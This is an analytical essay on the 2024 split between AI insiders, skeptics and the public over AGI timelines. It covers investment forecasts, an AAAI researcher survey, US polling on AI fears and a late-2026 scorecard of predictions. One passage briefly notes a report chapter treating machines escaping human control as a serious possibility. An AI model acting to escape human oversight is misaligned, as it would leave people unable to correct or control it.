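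Covello's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. He said that AI often produced nonsense even when his team asked it only to summarise. He also remembered hundreds of presentations in the early 2000s about what smartphones would do, much of which came true, and said nobody had a comparable roadmap for AI. Rangan admitted that AI had no "killer application" yet, but said that computing booms always start with infrastructure and the applications come last. Eric Sheridan, who covered internet companies for the bank, added that technology companies' spending as a share of revenue was not far out of line with earlier booms.

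Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated how much AI could add to American productivity in ten years. He reasoned that AI could change about 20% of tasks, but only 23% of those would be worth automating within the decade, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two studies of people using AI at work found average savings of 27% on labour costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives about 1.2%, roughly twice the 0.66% he reported. The interview seems to skip a step, and the numbers would match if wages were a little over half the cost of the work. He then lowered the 0.66% to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn. He thought this total ten-year productivity gain would raise GDP by about 0.9%.

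Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist using a similar method, estimated a productivity gain of 9.2% and a GDP gain of 6.1%. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. Briggs expected AI to automate 25% of tasks once companies had fully adopted it, and he counted the new kinds of work that displaced people would move into, which Acemoglu left out. The 23% is probably the least reliable number in Acemoglu's calculation, because he took it from a study of computer vision and applied it to language models as well.

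Neither forecast includes AGI. Briggs, the optimist, thought that estimates assuming superintelligence were possible but premature. Acemoglu agreed that AI might transform scientific research, but not within ten years. Aschenbrenner expected that transformation by about 2027, so Acemoglu's estimate assumes Aschenbrenner is wrong and can't be evidence that he is. Cahn's calculation has the same limit. Someone who expects AGI can answer that $600 billion is the pay of six million people earning $100,000 a year, and that drop-in remote workers could do far more than six million jobs, though this works only if those workers arrive before the money runs out.

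Covello thought enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent in the next 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. In the meantime he told investors to keep their shares in chipmakers and utilities, because bubbles can take a long time to burst. The press reported little of this. 404 Media's headline said that, according to Goldman Sachs, AI was "Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable", which was roughly Covello's opinion but certainly not Rangan's.

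### Whether bigger models would be enough

Aschenbrenner's argument also depended on extra computing power continuing to make AI more capable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT), as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta was spending billions of dollars on AI, so it is hard to attribute his doubts to distance from the industry.

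Acemoglu, who had similar doubts, said that many people in the industry seemed to believe that doubling the data and computing power would double a model's capability. He asked what doubling could mean for a task like customer service, since twice as much text from Reddit might help a model chat informally without helping it fix a customer's video service. His criticism is a little unfair to the laboratories, because the usual scaling laws do not predict twice the ability for twice the computing, as Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, has publicly pointed out. But nobody had a good way to say how much a tenfold increase in computing would improve a model's ability, and Aschenbrenner's comparisons of models to students of different ages had not solved that problem.

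Gary Marcus's complaint that language models are imitators is about what happens inside the model, while Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, looks at how much people do for it. People choose the problem, put it into a form the model can handle, design the model and gather the training data. The machine then does fairly simple calculation, mainly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a system with general intelligence would have to do the earlier steps itself.

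If Roitblat is right, some of the insiders' best evidence looks weaker. Aschenbrenner took GPT-4's rising score on METR's tasks as a sign that the model had abilities it had been unable to use. Roitblat could say the score rose because people had taken over more of the work. The scores fit both explanations, and METR couldn't easily separate them, because somebody there had to define each task before a model could attempt it. But most employees also get their problems from somebody else. A model that needed no more setting up than a junior engineer would meet many people's definition of AGI, even if it relied on people to define its problems.

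The most widely quoted evidence that experts shared these doubts came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then its president, led a panel of 24 researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report covering 17 topics. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) announced its publication on 7 March. The panel's survey of the AAAI community got 475 responses. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

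In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI, as TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* and many others reported. Belief in scaling was therefore a minority view among the researchers who answered, but the result is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% (some 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, all interested enough in the topic to choose it. The panel warned about this kind of bias in the chapter on physical AI.

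The question was also about scaling and gave no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could answer "very unlikely." Aschenbrenner was not counting on scaling alone either, and OpenAI's o1 had since shown some of the gains he expected from letting models think for longer. Whether a model trained to reason at length is a "current approach" or a new one is a judgment call, so two respondents with identical expectations could have answered differently.

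"Unlikely" can also cover a wide range of odds. Saunders put the chance of catastrophically dangerous AI by 2027 at 10% or more, so he could honestly have answered "unlikely" if the survey had asked about it. Yet he was one of the most worried people in Washington the week he testified.

Many respondents thought the missing piece was symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, as proof-checking programs do. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi argued that neural networks pick up statistical patterns without understanding concepts, so they still fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. She thought AGI, if it came at all, would come from combining neural networks with structured reasoning.

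That is a serious proposal, although a survey can't test it. Kannegieter had made the same point about arithmetic, and language models were getting better at reasoning without anyone making them half symbolic. The panel was more open-minded than the headlines suggested. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, reported the panel's verdict, but the panel wrote in its chapter on physical AI that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that matched or exceeded people.

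The survey's findings on measurement did more damage to the insiders' case. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was holding back research. Aschenbrenner's argument that the trend kept proving doubters wrong relied heavily on exams, which have clear answers that a model can learn to produce. Poor measurement is also a problem for skeptics, because it makes it harder to know what the models can't do.

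Some skeptics of scaling still worried about where AI might lead. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the report, told New Scientist that huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him without comparable efforts to understand what was going on. He also co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which treats it as a serious possibility that machines more capable than people could escape human control. The respondents showed a similar concern. Van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

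### Belief among friends

While the investors and academics argued about AI itself, other critics focused on the people who believed in it. In 2024 *The Atlantic* wrote about AI as a faith, and in 2025 an essay in *MIT Technology Review* treated AGI as a conspiracy theory. Jasmine Sun used the same religious vocabulary on jasmi.news when she wrote that one friend after another in San Francisco "started converting", though she was describing people she knew and liked.

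Belief in imminent AGI could become more common in San Francisco for ordinary reasons. People who expect AGI soon want to work on it, so they move there and join an AI lab, while people who think it is nonsense mostly stay where they are. This selection alone would make a lab's staff much more confident that AGI is near than AI researchers in general. Those who join then spend their days, and often their evenings, with others who made the same choice.

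They may also overestimate how much evidence they have heard. If ten friends tell you AGI is close, and each independently found evidence twice as likely to appear if AGI is close as if it isn't, your odds should rise by a factor of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If all ten read that evidence in the same essay, your odds should only double. The two cases would sound much the same in conversation. Aschenbrenner's few hundred people were probably closer to the second, since many of them relied on the same public trends.

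Financial interests discouraged doubt. When Goldman Sachs put Acemoglu's interview near the front of its report, Alex Kantrowitz wrote in TheWrap that it had become "somewhat heretical" to ask when the investment would pay off. Covello thought hype and the fear of missing out left the big technology companies no choice but to keep spending. Some believers had a direct financial stake. Aschenbrenner had an investment fund to promote, and by March 2025 the startup that Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI was worth $30 billion. Cahn returned to the question of when the spending would pay off on the Big Technology Podcast, which presented the pursuit of AGI as the reason companies kept spending.

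The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, made the political version of this case in a 2025 chapter on "AGI mythology". It argued that the prospect of AGI made the industry's plans look inevitable. On this view, no company has a reason to stop because another would build AGI anyway, and governments have an excuse to leave alone the AI systems already affecting people. The chapter also argued that the promise of AGI can be used to answer almost any objection about AI's harms. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the electricity that data centres use by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change and AI had a better chance of solving it.

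The claim that AI companies benefit from the belief that AGI is inevitable is persuasive, because anyone who thinks the outcome is fixed will argue only about who gets there first. In Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, the United States had to build superintelligence before China did. Some people at Goldman Sachs thought the companies had more choice than this language implies. In a later interview published by the bank, one of its analysts said that companies preferred overinvesting to underinvesting, but that the ones he covered did not talk as if they would spend regardless of the return.

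Other parts of the chapter are less convincing. The researchers write that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but their own notes cite the head of Google DeepMind saying five to ten years, and elsewhere they quote the industry's bold claims as "as little as two years". They also compare today's AI to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, an ambitious AI programme that failed after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, arguing that both relied on more computing power and data. But the later growth in computing power is a large part of why language models exist, so the comparison could just as well show that the idea was forty years early.

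The researchers also argue that warnings about human extinction help the industry by making flawed products sound all-powerful. This does happen, because a chatbot described as dangerously powerful sounds like a better investment than one known for getting customers' refunds wrong. But the argument doesn't explain well the motives of Leike, who gave up his job and complained in public about his employer, or Saunders, who asked the Senate for oversight. The chapter on ethics and safety that Russell co-chaired is more careful. It doubts that companies really benefit from a story in which their technology kills everyone, but accepts that a sense of inevitability may hinder any effective response.

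If the whole social account is correct, it would explain why an engineer in San Francisco expects AGI decades sooner than Dana, the dental practice manager in Ohio. It would not make AGI any further away, because people can pick up a true belief at a party as easily as a false one. But it can reduce the value of the belief as evidence. If people at the laboratories would expect AGI soon whether or not it was coming, their expectation is no evidence to an outsider. Anyone can still check the growth in computing power without relying on believers.

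The same kind of explanation also applies to the skeptics, though it doesn't show they were wrong. Academic AI has gone through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much, and the AAAI panel says the field learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. Someone trained in that culture would hesitate to predict AGI even when the evidence was good. A researcher who has spent a career on symbolic methods has reason to hope they will prove necessary. Sequoia backs startups, which do well when computing is cheap, and Cahn was publicly predicting that it would get cheap.

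The comparison with a faith would be strongest if believers kept moving the date whenever AGI failed to appear, and the AI Now researchers call AGI an "ever-shifting goalpost". That criticism is fair to anyone who says AGI is inevitable without saying when, but less fair to Aschenbrenner, who gave a year. Covello and Acemoglu also made forecasts that people could check, though Acemoglu's runs until 2034.

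## The case that the public was worried but did not make AI a priority

The third interpretation of the divide is that people outside the industry feared AI when a pollster brought it up but otherwise thought about other things, as Dana did in Ohio. Most Americans took no part in the argument between the laboratories and the skeptics, and their silence was easy to mistake for agreement with the skeptics.

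Polls can test much of this, though Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. Three pollsters have asked Americans the same question several times since ChatGPT appeared, and their results did not all move in the same direction in 2024.

### Concern from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected. It surveyed 5,410 adults on 12–18 August 2024 and 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. Pew Research Center (2025) reports the August 2024 survey alongside a survey of AI experts.

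Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an online survey by Gallup and Bentley University, which asked 5,835 adults between 29 April and 6 May 2024 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup (2025) asked 3,007 adults the same question on 5–12 May 2025. The latest results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

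| Percentage of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Think AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Think it does equal harm and good | – | – | 50 | 56 | 57 | 52 |

Public feeling about AI changed most between December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2023. About two-thirds of the people who became "more concerned" seem to have come from the undecided middle, which shrank from 46% to 36%. The "more concerned" share has since stayed within two points of 52%. Pew Research Center's 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so that year's result isn't strictly comparable. The next result, with the current wording, was almost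 identical, so the change in wording probably made little difference.

On this measure, public worry about AI did not fall in 2024. It did not rise either, although ChatGPT's successors improved a good deal over those three years.

In Gallup's polling, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points in the year to May 2024. People over 30 accounted for most of the fall, and most of those who changed their answer moved to the neutral one. By 2026 the share had risen back to within a point of where it started, led by younger adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

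Both results could be right. Someone who has spent a year using a chatbot to write emails, with no ill effects, may stop thinking AI does more harm than good and still feel uneasy about where it is going. Neither question mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction, so the answers reveal little about whether the public shared the fears of people like Leike and Saunders.

YouGov's series is closer to those fears. YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", with four answers from "very" to "not at all". The table combines those who were very or somewhat concerned.

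| Dates | Sample | Concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45 |

Some of the polls sampled all adults and others only adult citizens, but this seems to matter little, because two polls taken within days of each other in April 2023 sampled different groups and got the same result. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and weights them to match the national population, and most of the polls have a margin of error of about four points. The drop from 39% to 36% could therefore be chance, but the drop from 46% to 36% almost certainly isn't.

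The decline more likely reflects unusually high fear in April 2023 than later talk of a plateau. The lowest reading came a few weeks after reporters described slowing gains at the laboratories, but YouGov (2023) had already found a slight decline by that November, and YouGov found a larger one by March 2024, when few people were claiming that AI had stopped improving. In April 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems, and the fear may have faded with the headlines. If so, the general public did feel some hype fatigue, specifically with talk of doom.

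Other answers from the same polls fit this account. In March 2024, 42% of adult citizens thought AI's effects on society would be negative and 27% thought they would be positive. By December the two groups were nearly equal, at 34% and 35%, according to YouGov. YouGov (2025) found that 47% expected negative effects in June 2025, and that the share worried about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June of that year.

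Two of the three series show the public calmer about AI in 2024 than in 2023 or 2026. This fits poorly with a simple version of the third reading, in which the level of fear was constant and people expressed it only when asked. Even at the lowest point, more than a third of Americans were worried about extinction, but that share had fallen by about ten percentage points since the spring of 2023.

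### How much a worried answer means

People can say they are concerned about nearly anything if a pollster names it. In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked adult citizens how concerned they were about nine ways humanity might end. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66%, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI came fifth at 46%, just ahead of an act of God at 42% and an asteroid at 37%. Since 25% said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, many of the 46% may not have been very worried about AI.

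Before naming any of the nine possible causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about humanity ending for any reason. Only 43% said they were concerned. Taken literally, this contradicts their later answers, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race must be worried about the human race ending. The list seems to have put vivid pictures in people's heads and raised their concern. This is direct evidence for half of the third reading, that people felt much of the fear when asked and less of it beforehand.

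The wording is also ambiguous. People could say they were very concerned about "the possibility" of extinction because they thought it likely, or because they thought it would be dreadful even if it was unlikely. In the same poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity, so the concern wasn't only about how dreadful extinction would be. But some respondents were pessimistic in general. Over half thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years from some cause, and 18% thought so about the next ten years.

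The company designed the second poll to answer complaints about the first. In the first poll, people read about a proposed pause, along with the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", just before the extinction question. In the second, they got the question without that preamble and could answer that extinction was impossible, which 10% did. The result was 46% both times. The company also tried three versions of a question about the pause, one of them with the arguments on both sides, and support ranged only from 57% to 61%. These opinions were fairly stable, even if many people held them lightly.

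People worried far more about other harms from AI than about human extinction. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found 63% very concerned about deepfakes, which are video and audio fabricated with AI, and 18% very concerned about extinction. In 2024, Gallup found at least eight in ten adults concerned about the use of AI in hiring decisions, driving and medical advice, and three-quarters expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

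People were also less likely to expect AI to harm them than to harm society. In March 2024, YouGov found that 42% thought AI would be bad for society, but only 27% thought it would be bad for them. In the December poll, 62% of workers were not very or not at all concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, and 13% of Americans said this had happened to them or someone they knew. The gap remained in April 2026, when 61% thought AI would affect society a lot and 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. This may best explain how AI could worry most of the country but decide few votes. A person who expects AI to take other people's jobs has a reason to favour regulation, as 68% did in December 2024, but little reason to raise the issue.

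### Whether the public expected AGI

Some polls seem to show that the public expected AGI sooner than San Francisco did. Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, surveyed 1,099 US adults as a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It asked them to guess how many years it would take for the first artificial general intelligence to exist. The median answer was two years. A year before Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI was plausible by 2027, the typical American with a date in mind appeared to expect it by 2025.

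*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) makes that interpretation hard to sustain. The researchers deliberately left AGI undefined to see how people responded to the bare term. They asked separately about "human-level AI" and superintelligence, and the median estimate for each was five years, three years later than for AGI. AGI is usually defined as roughly human-level AI, so most respondents must have had something weaker in mind. Many had probably never met the term and were guessing from the words. "General intelligence" might have sounded like a description of ChatGPT, which 10% of the sample thought was already sentient.

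The two-year median also leaves out everyone who thought AGI would never arrive. How much this matters depends on how many there were. In a hypothetical sample where 30% of people said "never" and 70% gave a date, the overall median would be the date by which about 71% of those who gave one expected AGI. If their guesses were widely spread, that could easily be ten or twenty years away.

In the same survey, 63% of people who had an opinion agreed with a statement in support of banning AGI that is smarter than humans. This is better evidence of concern than of belief that AGI is coming, because people can want to ban something they don't expect to see, as many do with human cloning. They could also agree with the statement without giving anything up. Still, the result suggests that few Americans were hostile to the aims of people like Leike.

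Belief in AGI drops sharply when researchers describe it in plain words. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults, about a quarter of the random sample invited, conducted between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those put it more than 20 years away. Of the six predictions in the survey, this was the one the fewest people expected, while 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs.

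The gap between two years and more than twenty is too big to put down to differences between Sweden and the United States, though "all types of jobs" is a stricter test than most insiders would set, because it includes plumbing and nursing. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. These answers could be consistent if a superintelligence might still be bad at some jobs, but it seems more likely that people drew on films to answer the first question and on their experience of work to answer the second.

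Pollsters get higher numbers from Americans when they ask about intelligence in general. In a poll by Public First, 55% of Americans thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same share as the year before. In March 2024, YouGov found that 44% thought AI would probably become more intelligent than people eventually, and another 14% thought it already was. Those 14% were perhaps thinking of how much a computer knows or how fast it answers. By April 2026 the models were much better, but the share who thought AI was already smarter than people had fallen to 10%.

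Poll answers can also seem to contradict each other. Android Central (2025) covered a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, taken for Yahoo in October 2025, under the headline claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, for example if AI helped someone make a weapon that destroyed humanity, but few respondents probably had such a case in mind.

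The clearest evidence about belief comes from two questions that don't mention general intelligence. In the April 2026 poll, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in a decade. The table gives the share of respondents who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than people.

| Task | Better now (%) | Better in ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|
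| Creating software | 34 | 37 |
| Conducting scientific research | 26 | 28 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22 | 31 |
| Driving cars | 14 | 22 |
| Running a business | 12 | 14 |

Each respondent saw a random selection of the tasks, so the differences of two or three points are too small to distinguish from no change. The insiders' argument depends on the fastest gains coming in software and research, where most of the public expected ten more years of progress to make almost no difference. People expected slightly more from driverless cars and medical diagnosis, perhaps because these were easier to picture.

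These interviews took place two years later, when people had seen much better systems, so public opinion in 2024 is unlikely to have been closer to San Francisco's. The third reading is right that the public did not scoff at AI, but "not disbelief" overstates how much people believed. Many would agree that machines might one day be smarter than us, but far fewer seem to have held the belief that mattered to Aschenbrenner, that the next few years would be very different from the last few.

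### Boos, glue and a fan letter

In 2024 some people showed outside the polls that they were sick of AI. On Tuesday 12 March, at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas, the organisers opened the premiere of the film *The Fall Guy* with a short reel of speakers praising AI. The audience booed it, according to *Festival crowd boos at video of conference speakers* (Fonseca, 2024). In the clips Quartz quoted, speakers told the audience to stop resisting AI. One said, "Be one of those people that leverages AI, don't be run over by it."

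Many in the SXSW audience that booed the AI videos were probably writers and actors who had spent much of 2023 on strike, partly to limit what studios could do with AI, according to a Variety report that Slashdot's *SXSW Audiences Loudly Boo Festival Videos Touting the Virtues of AI* reproduced in part. The audience was therefore not a random sample of filmgoers, and the strikers in it were hardly bored by AI. They may well have thought it would take their work, which is closer to the laboratories' view of what AI could do than to Covello's.

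Google caused the year's other two embarrassments. In May it began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of search results in the United States, and within days people were sharing examples of terrible advice, such as eating a small rock every day or mixing glue into pizza sauce. Kannegieter later used the glue example against Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a high schooler. Then, during the Paris Olympics, Google ran a television advertisement called "Dear Sydney", in which a father asks its Gemini chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers thought a child should write her own fan letter, and Google withdrew the advertisement from television in early August, the same week that Fortune described generative AI falling off its pedestal.

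The summaries' errors, such as a recommendation to eat rocks, made AI harder to fear and gave millions of people a reason to doubt that AGI was close. Viewers of the advertisement had little doubt that Gemini could write the letter, but they disliked the idea that anyone would want it to. A better model could have fixed the summaries, but it would have made the objection to the advertisement stronger.

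The December 2024 YouGov poll shows no sign that either episode turned the country against AI. In March, just after the booing in Austin, YouGov found that 45% of adult citizens did not trust AI to give accurate information and 40% described themselves as skeptical about it. In December, after a summer of jokes about glue, the figures were 40% and 36%. Both changes are close to the margin of error, but a backlash would have raised the figures, not lowered them. Distrust of AI's accuracy did not reach 50% until June 2025. The episodes show a lot about what annoyed people who write, act or post online, and perhaps something about how badly the companies misjudged their customers, but the national mood was milder than the clips suggested.

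### Where AI ranked in 2024

The best evidence of which problems people considered most important is a question Gallup asks regularly, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words (Gallup, 2025). In early 2024, the top answers were immigration (28%), the government (20%), the economy in general (12%) and inflation (11%), according to ArcaMax's commentary on the data, *Health care is not a top issue in 2024. COVID-19 explains why* (2024). From August to October, between 41% and 44% of people named some economic problem, and about a third did after the November election.

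Gallup's published table has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which would also include complaints about phones and social media. In seven monthly readings that seem to date from 2025, that category never got more than 1%, and in four of them it was too small to register. AI was in the news even more in 2025 than in 2024, so the share in 2024 was probably no higher. Yet 36% told YouGov in December 2024 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, which fits the view that the public was worried about AI but did not make it a priority.

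The question makes every problem compete with every other, so a low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that people are unconcerned. Health care came 16th in the early 2024 results, after playing a central part in the elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022. The commentary that reported this argued that health care had not become any less important to people. Immigration had displaced it in their minds. Fears about AI could similarly be hidden in answers about jobs or the government. But health care had ranked near the top before and could return there, while there is no sign that AI had ever been on the list.

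This pattern continued after 2024. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI would probably make humanity extinct but only 6% put it among their top two issues.

Few people had much contact with AI, which may partly explain why they did not make it a priority. In March 2024, YouGov found that 22% of adult citizens had used a chatbot in the previous month and 10% thought they knew a great deal about AI. By December, it found that 39% used AI tools of some kind at least a few times a month. The size of the increase is uncertain, because YouGov first put the share who ever used AI in March 2024 at 44% and later at 51%. Even in April 2026, only 18% used AI tools daily, while 26% never used them and another 17% used them less than once a month. Insiders, by contrast, used the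 best available models every day, which contributed to their conviction that AGI was near.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI more are more or less afraid of it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never did. Age explains some of this gap, since adults under 30 were heavier users and twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. In December 2024, people who thought they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than average, at 49%. But Gallup found that more knowledgeable people were generally less concerned about AI's effects, and in June 2025 half of weekly users expected it to be good for society.

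Heavy users, like many insiders, seem to have taken both the benefits and the risks of AI more seriously. Most people in 2024 saw AI as something that other people used and that would hurt other people. They were usually uneasy about it when asked, but it was rarely the first thing they wanted to talk about.

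## Whose reading of AI progress has held up

As of December 2026, most of the 2024 predictions that gave a date can be checked. AI has kept getting much better, as insiders predicted, though skeptics were right that most companies would be slow to gain from it. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's best-known claim, that AGI was plausible by 2027, is still a year away.

### What each side could see in 2024

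Most people judged AI by the products they could use, which improved little in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. METR, whose tests Aschenbrenner relied on, later estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about four minutes for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year later. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that things had been quiet in public since GPT-4 because the next models were still in development.

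Meanwhile, OpenAI staff were teaching models to reason. Language models had improved mostly through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. For o1, OpenAI added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning its way to correct answers, and the model did better the longer it thought. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model in December. Before the preview, outsiders had to rely on rumours, such as press reports in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems.

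In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. The reporters relied largely on insiders, who seem to have been right. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* found underwhelming.

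But the reports were about one way of improving models, though many readers took them to be about AI in general. Altman posted "there is no wall", and on 20 December OpenAI announced o3. On a set of puzzles like the ARC ones Kannegieter had cited that summer, o3 scored 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computing. The best AI score in the summer had been 43%. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which may have helped its score a little. Kannegieter was right that progress on reasoning would need new methods, but he had expected them to take much longer.

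The public couldn't use o3 until April 2025. For about four months before that, the best evidence against a plateau was a model that only OpenAI and a few testers could try. Someone who judged AI by the free chatbot on their phone had decent reason to think progress had stalled.

### The claims and the record

The table covers Aschenbrenner's dated claims and the skeptics' main ones.

| Claim made in 2024 | Record by December 2026 |
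|---|---|
| AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025/26 | Right about exams and many checkable tasks, unproven for whole jobs |
| AGI is plausible by 2027 | Open |
| The largest computing clusters will keep growing tenfold every two years | On track |
| A big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Probably missed, by less than a factor of two |
| The US government will have an AGI project by 2027/28 | Not yet due, with little sign of one |
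| AI has stopped making large gains | Wrong |
| Scaling up language models will not be enough | Partly right |
| AI revenue is too small for the spending | Still true on Sequoia's arithmetic, but revenue is growing faster |
| Companies will be slow to benefit | Mostly right so far |

### Outpacing college graduates

Aschenbrenner predicted in the PDF dated 6 June 2024 that AI would outpace "college graduates" by 2025/26, but he wrote "many college graduates" in the web version. The weaker claim in the web version is the fairer one to score.

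AGI Friday said in autumn 2025 that Aschenbrenner's prediction about homework and exams had "absolutely" come true, and called AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad the biggest surprise. Aschenbrenner had also singled out GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model at the time scored about 60%, against about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field, and he expected the next generation or two of models to beat the test. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts that forecast as correct.

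Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist. Aschenbrenner had written that letting models think for the equivalent of months would bring an "insane jump in capability", and o1 appeared three months later. More accurately, no such model was public, since Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that April. By his own account, the essay drew on San Francisco gossip as well as public information. If the forecast came from public information, he read it unusually well, but if it came from gossip or his work at OpenAI, it supports the simpler explanation that insiders knew more.

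METR's time horizons show the improvement since then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists every figure in the table except the last. Faster, Please! discussed that result in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (May 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
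| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

Even people who follow these numbers closely have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes predicting that the best model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted horizon within weeks.

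METR's staff readily say that the later figures are shaky. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The test suite has few tasks that are too hard for the newest models, so METR can tell that a model is good but not how good. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added longer ones, it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

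Other critics object to ranking tasks by how long they take people. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into the tasks but thought this ranking made little sense. Fithian's (2026) statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, partly supports him. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose with human time much as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

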